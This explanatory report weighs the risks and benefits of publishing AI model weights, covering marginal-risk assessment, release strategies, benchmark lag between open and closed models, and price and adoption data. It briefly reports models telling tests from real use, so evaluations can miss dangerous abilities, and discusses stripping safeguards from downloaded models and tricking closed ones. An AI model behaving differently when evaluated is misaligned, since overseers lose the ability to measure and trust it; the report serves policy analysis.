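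The letter's signatories concede much of this, writing that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. But many users lack both the skill and the motive to remove safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues, and deleting a model from a site such as Hugging Face creates a significant barrier for casual offenders. Kapoor and colleagues add that hosts know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. None of this would stop a determined attacker who has a copy of the model and a machine to run it on.

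Defenders of release reply that closed models fail too. People trick them into answering harmful requests, remove their safety training through fine-tuning services that some developers sell, or steal their weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer. This is fair, so the right comparison is with a closed model whose filters sometimes fail. But when a closed lab discovers misuse, it can close the account and improve the filter, which helps prevent further misuse unless someone has stolen the weights.

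A made-up example shows the value of another chance to decide. Suppose a developer thinks its new model is 95% likely to be harmless. If it is harmless, publishing it now brings 10 units of benefit. If it isn't, criminals find a use for it that does 300 units of harm. On average, publishing now is worth 9.5 − 15, or −5.5. Now suppose the developer sells access for six months first, and publishes only if no such use turns up. The delay reduces the benefit to 7, but the average rises to 6.65 because the developer never publishes the dangerous model.

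The example assumes that six months are long enough to discover the danger, and that the lab can contain it in the meantime. It also assumes that criminals can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, since waiting would prevent very little if they could.

### Rivals, and the public

Rival companies and hostile governments can download an open-weight model too. In 2024, critics of Meta's releases argued that capable weights should stay private because America's geopolitical rivals would benefit from them. That argument depends on those rivals being unable to get equally good models elsewhere. This is now hard to believe of China, whose labs publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and thinks that is good.

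Amodei's worry about China is also different, mainly that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether that government also publishes the weights. Preventing that outcome depends on who can train the best models, and Meta's release policy probably has little effect on this, except that a rival could learn from the weights if Meta's model were better than its own.

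Another objection is that the public does not control open release. Even if published weights restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta and Mistral decide what to publish, when, and when to stop, and the people a release might harm have no say. Meta has authorized a committee of its board to approve the safety criteria for releases and to audit whether releases meet them. But Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes and so effectively determines who sits on the board, as Sources, a technology newsletter, points out.

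This is right, but closed labs also make decisions without asking the public, and a public body can't keep a copy of their models. A city council that has downloaded a model can at least set its own rules for it. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for adding public oversight than against release. Fight for the Future presumably agrees, since it supports open weights and opposes Meta.

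### Marginal risk

Most of these disputes come back to what attackers could do already. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their two examples is sexual images of real people made without their consent:

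1. **Threat.** Say who would do what, and with what resources. Here individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Existing risk.** Say how bad the problem is without open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 such images of women.
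3. **Existing defences.** Say what already limits the harm. Social media sites can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns.
4. **Added risk.** Say what open-weight models change. Somebody can fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it with no skill at all. A closed lab can block such requests, but a user can easily get round the guardrails on a downloaded model.
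5. **Cost of defence.** Say how hard it would be to deal with the added risk. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading. Sites can still remove the images and the specially tuned models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Say what the conclusion depends on. Safeguards on future models would not help much, for instance, because people would go on misusing the ones already published.

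Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk here is considerable and that a defence seems hard. (This is about image generators rather than the language models that Meta and Mistral are best known for.)

Their other example is software that automatically finds security holes. In February 2024 they judged its marginal risk to be low, because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could use the new models too. They stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Given the hacking incidents that Aguirre cites, somebody should now redo the analysis. The framework makes this fairly easy, because it shows which assumptions to check.

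The framework also explains why people reading the same studies disagreed so much. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information is also on Wikipedia, so experiments are needed to show whether the model adds anything. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six skipped or only partly covered some of the framework's steps. Four, including the analysis of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues, offered no evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but the studies did not establish what people cited them for. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was available before.

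Kapoor and colleagues admit that their steps apply only to dangers somebody has thought of and provide no way to weigh added risk against added benefit. The second limit matters because the benefit of a release, like its risk, depends on what is already available. If a model adds no risk because three others are just as good, it probably doesn't disperse much power either, so its publisher can't very well claim both that it transforms access to AI and that it changes nothing for criminals.

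Some government ministries and other buyers cannot or will not use Chinese models, while criminals have no reason to avoid them. A Western model that only matches the Chinese ones could therefore be of considerable use to those buyers while adding very little to what criminals can already do. This may be the best argument for the releases that Meta and Mistral actually make, as opposed to open weights in general, but it holds only if their models are no more useful to criminals than the Chinese models already available.

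### When small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues note. Suppose a regulator blocks any release that would raise the expected damage from cyberattacks by more than 5%, compared with what is already available. If each new model raises it by 2%, every one of them passes. After 35 releases, or about three years at a dozen a year, the expected damage has doubled, even though no one decided that a doubling was acceptable.

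Competition makes this worse. Moonshot can point to DeepSeek's last model, Meta to Moonshot's, and Mistral to Meta's, and each can truthfully say that its release adds very little risk. The existing risk in the assessment comes partly from earlier releases that passed the same test.

A regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, and limit the total increase in risk. But once the total reached that limit, the regulator would block the next model even if criminals already had ten like it, so the public would lose the model's benefits without becoming any safer.

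Marginal risk is the better measure for deciding whether to block a particular model, because it shows what blocking that model would achieve. The running total is better for deciding whether the whole series needs a rule, which would have to bind every developer, including Chinese ones, to do much good. No company can solve this by holding back alone. But a company that makes this argument is also excusing its own releases, and if every company does so, the total risk keeps growing.

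The risk of a release can also grow after an assessor has approved it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek R1. Better reasoning made the model more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards, and later fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards further. The framework proposes agreeing in advance on which changes would trigger a new evaluation. Once the weights are published, a new evaluation can lead to warnings and better defences, but the developer can't recall the model.

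### Between open and closed

Developers have more options than keeping the weights or publishing them. Bengio and colleagues describe a range that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. Next come models available through an app, through an API, or through an API that also allows fine-tuning. After these come published weights, and finally weights published with the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. The think tank CFG's *Beyond the binary* also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. People who take a middle position mostly propose one of three things.

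#### Staged release

A developer that releases in stages gives a model to a small group first and to more people later, as long as nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest over nine months. In the made-up example above, this is the developer that waits six months, so it can still change its plans based on what it learns in that time.

However, the developer has to be willing to stop, and the early stages have to involve the model it eventually publishes. Mistral's preview of Large 4 meets neither condition, because the company had already promised the weights and kept training the model after the preview. It looks more like a product launch than a test the model could fail. Sources makes a similar point about Meta's new board committee, which will be useful only if it can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest.

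#### Capability thresholds

A threshold is a rule that a developer or regulator sets in advance. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, nobody publishes its weights until certain protections are in place. This fits the position of Amodei, who regards harmless open-weight models as a public good and wants mandatory safety tests before release for open and closed models alike, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A threshold also deals with accumulation, because it limits what a model can do regardless of what other companies have published.

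It depends heavily on the tests, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. And since anyone can fine-tune published weights, the tester has to find out what the model could do after somebody has tried hard to make it dangerous. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes the more political objection that Anthropic opposes a ban but wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Any test strict enough to matter will stop some models that people want. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from that, which is a reason to have somebody else set the threshold.

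#### Release behind the frontier

A developer can also publish only models some months behind the best closed ones, which is roughly what Meta does now. Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for two months before publishing a version of it. During that time, Meta could watch how people misused the model while it could still respond, and defenders had time to prepare.

The delay gives less protection than it seems to. Criminals who used the closed version had to get past Meta's filters, but the download has none, so its release may still let them do things they couldn't do before. A fixed delay also does not limit how dangerous a published model can be. If closed models become able to do something catastrophic, open-weight models will follow once the delay has passed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the best closed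 models, so Meta could avoid those checks indefinitely by staying a little behind, no matter how capable its models become.

A long delay also weakens the case for publishing. A customer gets less bargaining leverage from a model that has fallen far behind, and defenders who rely on it may face attackers with something better. The delay has to be long enough to reveal dangers but short enough to leave the model useful, and it is not obvious that any length satisfies both.

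### What the evidence has to settle

Some of the disagreement is about values, and no measurement will end it. People differ on how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept to keep power from concentrating, and on whether a company may take that risk on behalf of everyone else. But the arguments also rest on claims that evidence can support or undermine:

- Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones to serve as a real alternative. If they are not, release disperses little power.
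- Customers and governments actually use them that way, getting better prices or carrying on when a supplier cuts them off.
- Operators really control a model they have downloaded, and the publisher's licence does not take much of that control back.
- Attackers can remove safeguards cheaply, and the methods meant to make safeguards last do not work well.
- A model without safeguards helps people do serious harm beyond what they could do with a search engine, a closed model or an older download.
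- Criminals and hostile states use models from Meta and Mistral in practice, and would find it hard to replace them.
- Defenders gain at least as much from a release as attackers do.
- Publishers test for the dangers that matter and would hold a model back if it failed.

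## Benchmark measurements: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. A shorter lag gives customers a better alternative to closed models, but it also gives criminals a more capable model to run without a closed lab's filters.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as time for security teams with access to the best closed models to strengthen their defences before attackers get similar models.

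### How the measurement works

To measure the lag, researchers need to put models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) rarely stays useful long enough, because models eventually get almost everything right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, combines many benchmarks in its Progress Index. According to the company's *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), the index uses item response theory, a method also used to score school exams. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare two models that took partly different tests. The company's better-known Intelligence Index combines ten current tests, but these change between versions, so it is less suited to comparisons over several years.

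For that reason Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

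The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a stronger model, so a launch-day figure is always the lowest. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), would shorten the lag to 52 days. But nobody could download the model for another twelve days, and until then it was no more of an outside option than any other closed model.

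### The estimates since 2024

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about a year. In early 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o1 had beaten the best downloadable model of its time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 29 points on hard maths problems. DeepSeek then published R1 in January 2025, and Raschka puts that model 130 days behind the closed models at launch.

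In October 2025, Epoch AI published a much lower average lag of 3.5 months for the period since January 2023. The estimate was rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI repeated the estimate for January to May 2026 and got four months. When Kimi K3 came out that July, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggested that the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, was now more like three to five.

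The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu published in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's overall estimate was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

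In October 2026, Epoch AI published its own figure for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The most recent general estimate is Raschka's, from 3 December. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The best open-weight model available to a ministry that refuses to run Chinese ones is therefore about three months behind the best one available to a criminal who will run any model.

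### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat near-ties. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model's lead isn't statistically clear. For the 2026 estimate, it recalculated its index many times on resampled test scores and counted a match whenever the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that lost in 90% of them would still count. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

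Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the measured lag can depend on the method. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Llama's release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Llama scored 128 and Claude 130, which Epoch AI counted as a lag of zero. Raschka, who uses a different index and allows no such margin, puts Llama 71 days behind at launch, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

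The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public benchmarks with those on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also thinks its own estimates may be too low, because developers of open-weight models plausibly tune them harder for the public tests. A company's own work is in effect a private test, so the lag there is probably closer to eight to ten months.

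Averages across many subjects also hide large differences between them. On a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card take up to a year to match the best ones, so Kimi's three-month lag matters little to someone who wants to run a model at home.

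Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven are therefore compatible. Barry measured one skill, and did so before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

### What three or six months amounts to

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much worse the open-weight model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

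If open-weight models improve at the same pace as closed models, one that is *m* months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6), which is about 1.8 for three months and 3.2 for six. If the best closed model can manage 24-hour tasks, an open-weight model three months behind would manage tasks of about 13.5 hours, and one six months behind about 7.5 hours.

The lag can therefore shrink without bringing customers any closer to the best models. In early 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the best models could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model six months behind could. If the lag has halved since then but closed models are improving twice as fast, a customer with a downloaded model still faces about the same gap in task length.

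A firm that needs only two-hour tasks done can use any of these models, but one that would pay to automate the longest tasks possible has no real alternative to a closed lab. This is true however short the lag is, because open models are in what Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up".

The danger of misuse depends on what open models can do, however far they trail closed ones. A criminal whose plan needs a model that can work alone for eight hours only has to wait until somebody publishes one. If the lag stays at three months while all models improve, customers gain no leverage over closed labs, but the downloadable models become more dangerous unless defences improve as quickly.

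Price also complicates the comparison. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore give a weaker open-weight model many more attempts. The extra attempts help most on short tasks where one success is enough, and less if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

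### Where Mistral stands

In its summary of the release, Mistral says Large 4 leads open-weight models in both coding and defensive security, but the charts it published with the weights support a weaker claim.

| Test | Large 4 | Best other open-weight model in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code that a project's maintainer would accept) | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
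| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 48% | GLM-5.3, effectively level |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding, reproducing and patching security flaws) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% |

The two coding leads are so small that rerunning the tests might reverse them. In security, Large 4 comes third because MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 56%, also beats it. Large 4's clearest advantage is efficiency. It used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index, which is probably worth more than an extra point or two to a customer who pays by the token.

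Closed models are well ahead. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost 20 points more than Mistral's Large 4. Mistral also reports blind comparisons in which graders chose between two models' answers to the same coding request. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of comparisons, but chose Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 in 78%.

None of these charts includes Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi for six days when Mistral released its own model's weights on 29 October, but did not publish Kimi's weights until six days later. Mistral could therefore fairly leave Kimi out of a comparison of open-weight models, but its claim to lead may have been out of date within a week. Artificial Analysis's comparison page now ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo highest among open-weight models for overall ability, followed by Tencent's Hy4 and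 Ling 3.2 Flash. Neither Large 4 nor Muse Spark Open is in that group.

At least two Chinese models had already done better on the security test, so Large 4 probably added little to the capabilities attackers could download. It still helped defenders who avoid Chinese models.

### Where Meta stands

Meta's models used to trail the best closed models by much less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes Llama 2 70B as the first open model to approach the best closed ones, and Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched them by Epoch AI's measure. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3. A week later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58.

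The gap is much wider on some coding work. In Mistral's chart, Muse Spark Open scores 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while GLM-5.3 scores 40%. A rival chose to publish that comparison, and one test is a poor summary of a model, but the result still matters to a company looking for a coding agent.

Meta introduced Muse Spark Open on 15 October as the most capable American open-weight model to date. Amazon took that title 47 days later, when it published the weights of Ergo. Raschka gives no separate figure for Meta's model, but the ranking implies a minimum lag. If Ergo leads the American open-weight models, Muse Spark Open scores no higher, so a closed model must have reached its level at least 177 days before 3 December, or 128 days before Meta's launch. Meta's policy of publishing models below its best has therefore produced a lag of at least four months, although the company sold the closed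 version for only about two months first.

### Llama 4 and tuning for the test

The best-known dispute over an open-weight model's scores involves Meta's Llama 4. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that Maverick, the larger of the two published models, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a site where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The score ranked Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

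But people could not download the model ranked on LMArena, which Meta had tuned for conversation and described in its announcement as an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised, and LMArena changed its own rules. It then added the published version of Maverick, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on the test questions.

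Epoch AI's index scores the published version of Maverick at 133.5, a level that closed models had passed with o1-mini on 12 September 2024. By that measure, Maverick was nearly seven months behind closed models at launch, though its first LMArena ranking misleadingly suggested almost no lag.

A developer can also tune the model it actually publishes for a particular test. Large 4 gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench between its preview and the release of its weights, and part of that gain may be skill at the test's particular kind of task. However, Large 4 also did well on FrontierCode, and tuning is a harder explanation to support there because the company Cognition keeps that test private.

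Companies' own scores are sometimes close to outside results. Moonshot's tests showed Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then placed it three points below Opus 5.5 and two above Astra, as Willison noted. The Llama 4 episode is mainly a reason to check that an outside tester ran the same weights the public can download.

### Copying closed models, and models nobody can buy

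A developer can also catch up by buying access to a closed model, sending it many requests, and training on the replies. This is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, but it may raise scores on familiar kinds of test more than it helps with unusual work. Few developers have a reason to disclose how much they do this, so outsiders can't tell how much longer the three-month lag would be without it.

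If open-weight developers depend heavily on copying closed models, closed labs have some control over the lag. They could block accounts that seem to be collecting training data, or stop selling their best models widely. Open-weight developers would then have less to copy and might fall further behind, which would reduce both customers' leverage over closed labs and the danger from open-weight models.

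Closed labs already keep some models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, was also good at building such tools on its own. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

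Raschka counts a closed model only if the public can use it, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This hardly matters to a customer negotiating a contract, who can't buy an unreleased model anyway. But it matters a great deal to the argument that open weights keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, because a lab using a much stronger model internally could be far more than three months ahead without public benchmarks showing it.

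## Market records: prices, adoption and the withdrawal of access

If open-weight models give customers leverage, a closed lab should charge less when a downloadable model is nearly as good, and customers should cope better when a supplier cuts them off. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices sharply in 2026, and in June many customers lost access to a closed model overnight, but neither event is a clean test of the theory.

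### Paying six times as much

Some of the best price data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between open and closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter's daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025 with the models' test scores. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost about six times as much as open-weight models, which scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

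Competition between hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five platforms offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

It is harder to explain why customers kept paying for closed models. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Comparing models with similar prices and scores, Nagle and Yue estimate that open ones were used 63% to 88% less, although some versions of the estimate are not statistically significant. They also calculate that if everyone using a closed model switched to a better and cheaper open one wherever one existed, average prices on OpenRouter would fall by about 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year.

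That figure is very rough, since OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market. It also rests on the assumption that customers care only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers might also be paying for other things, such as a supplier they can hold liable or prompts that already work. Some customers are misinformed. Organisations told Nagle and Yue they feared that foreign operatives could intercept queries to a foreign model, even one running on the organisation's own machines.

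Low use of open-weight models is not in itself evidence that they give customers no leverage, since a customer can benefit from one without running it. Prices are stronger evidence against the theory. If cheap alternatives put much pressure on closed labs, closed models that were both worse and more expensive than those alternatives should have come down in price, but prices within a model family hardly moved during those months. Nagle and Yue think open models "likely" hold closed prices down, but they don't test this.

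The paper estimates that users of open-weight models would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if those models disappeared and they had to buy closed ones instead. But this assumes that closed labs would leave their prices alone after losing their cheapest competitors, whereas the leverage argument is that they would raise them. On the paper's estimate of a $35.1 billion market, customers of closed models spend about $33.7 billion. If open weights keep closed prices just 5% lower, those customers save about $1.8 billion a year, more than the highest estimate for users of open models. So most of the benefit of open weights could go to people who never use them, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it does.

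### The price cuts of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for cheap, routine work. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80% (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, and Nolan (2026) asked in *What AI slowdown?* whether this was a race to the bottom.

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The first price is for text the model reads, and the second is for text it writes. The September prices come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the price war.

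| | June–July 2026 | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's strongest public model | Fable 5: 10 / 50 | Fable 5.1: 10 / 50 |
| Anthropic's next model down | Opus 5: 5 / 25 | Opus 5.5: 4 / 20 |
| OpenAI's strongest public model | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 / 30 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 / 50 |
| OpenAI's Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 / 30 | GPT-6 Sol: 2 / 10 |
| OpenAI's Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna: 1 / 6 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.10 / 0.50 |

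Luna's price fell by at least 90% in three months, while the price of the best model stayed the same at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Leverage from open weights would produce this pattern, because a lab has to cut prices only where a download is a realistic substitute. If the cuts had come purely from cheaper computing, one would expect the top models to get cheaper too. (Astra may simply be a bigger model that costs more to run.)

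A more direct sign is the chart OpenAI published when it announced the July cut, which plotted quality against cost per task and included DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Woolf points out that Luna would have lost that comparison at its old price. Companies don't usually include a competitor in their charts unless they expect customers to make the same comparison.

But other pressures were pushing prices down in the same months. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win customers from Anthropic, and was acting early because it expected Anthropic to do the same. Huxiu also reported that the cost of running models had fallen more than 280-fold in about two years. Companies whose AI agents use huge numbers of tokens had begun to choose models by cost per task. Both labs were also preparing to sell shares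 to the public, and Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) presents the price war as part of that contest. Any of these pressures could have led to price cuts even if there had been no open-weight models on the market.

To separate the causes, a researcher could track prices after the release of a strong open-weight model, comparing closed models that it nearly matches with closed models well above its level. If only the first group got cheaper, that would be fairly good evidence of leverage. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses release dates to study government bonds instead, and finds that US Treasury yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. This may reflect what investors expect from the economy, but neither this result nor Nagle and Yue's data isolates the effect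 of open-weight models on what a closed lab charges.

Even if open weights caused the 2026 price cuts, Meta and Mistral can have contributed little. Every cut in the table came before Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4. The July cut to Luna also came before Muse Glimmer, and within weeks of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. The open-weight model on OpenAI's chart was Chinese.

### Mistral and Meta are not always the cheap option

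It is no longer safe to assume that an open-weight model is cheaper than a closed one, as it was in 2025. Mistral charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Medium 3.5 at its release in April 2026, according to heise's *Mistral AI*. At those prices, ten million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $22.50. The same number of tokens costs $1.50 with GPT-6 Luna, $30 with GPT-6 Sol and $150 with Fable 5.1.

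The launch material that Franzen (2026) reviewed in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* included no API price for the Large 4 preview. Artificial Analysis rated the preview about level with Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but found that it cost more than four times as much per task as open-weight models of similar ability, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. The version Mistral published three weeks later is considerably better, so it probably compares more favorably. Muse Spark Open has no single price, because each host sets its own.

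A customer who threatens to leave Luna for a Western open-weight model therefore has little leverage, at least on price. The threat seems stronger against Fable or Astra because the customer would save more, but open-weight models are also furthest from matching those models. It should work best against models in between, such as Opus and Sol.

The analyst Nick Patience goes further, arguing in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models don't need market share to set the price. That fairly describes the bottom of the market, but it is harder to believe of the top, where two closed labs were both charging $10 and $50 in September.

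### Discounts that nobody announces

List prices don't reflect the prices that large customers negotiate. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report on the company's draft prospectus that Patience cites. They spent more than $1.5 billion each on average and almost certainly negotiated their prices.

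If a customer got a better deal from a closed lab by pointing to an open-weight model, neither side would have much reason to say so. The customer would show its competitors how to get the same discount, and the lab would invite every other customer to ask for one. A lab that knows a bank has been testing an open-weight model such as Kimi may also offer a lower price before the bank mentions it. The lack of well-known cases is therefore only weak evidence that customers have no leverage.

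Government contracts might be better evidence, because many are published, but they show the price a ministry agreed to and seldom what the lab first asked for. To learn whether an open-weight model affected the terms, someone would have to interview the negotiators, or compare the terms of ministries that had tested an alternative with those of ministries that had not.

### Which open-weight models people use

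Developers' habits are easier to observe than negotiations. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading outdated models that nobody really uses.

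Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. French developers, including Mistral, had 1.0%.

Download figures are an imperfect measure of Meta's decline. Most downloads in the early years were of small models that classify text or help search it, so Meta did not directly lose its 2021 users to DeepSeek. Volunteers and small companies also repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, and those downloads count toward the repackager's total in the headline figures. One such group had 16.4% of recent downloads, more than any lab. A repackaged version of Meta's Llama 3.2 was among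 the ten most downloaded recent models, though Meta was not among the top ten developers. When Longpre and colleagues credited downloads to the original developer instead, the three American companies still declined.

Downloads are also a poor guide to who could leave a closed lab. A company may download a model once and then send it a million requests a day. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with about 400 million weights or fewer, compared with 675 billion for Mistral Large 3. Someone who downloads a model that small is probably building a search tool or a phone app and would not have bought Fable 5 for it. The data stop before Large 3, Muse Spark Open and Large 4 came out, so they can't show whether Mistral or Meta has recovered since.

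OpenRouter's records are more recent and count actual use. Longpre and colleagues distrust them because the marketplace has a limited range of users and its figures overrepresent models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere. The records are still worth considering because they show such a large change. In the spring of 2026, whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* still put the open-weight share of tokens at less than 30% and described it as stable. The investor Tunguz (2026) then reported 69.1% for a single week around the start of June. He counted only tokens credited to a named model, so the two figures may not be comparable, and a single week doesn't establish a trend. Even so, the open-weight share was clearly well above the 20% that Nagle and Yue found a year earlier.

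The gains went mainly to Chinese labs. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax were near the top of OpenRouter's rankings that June, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168.

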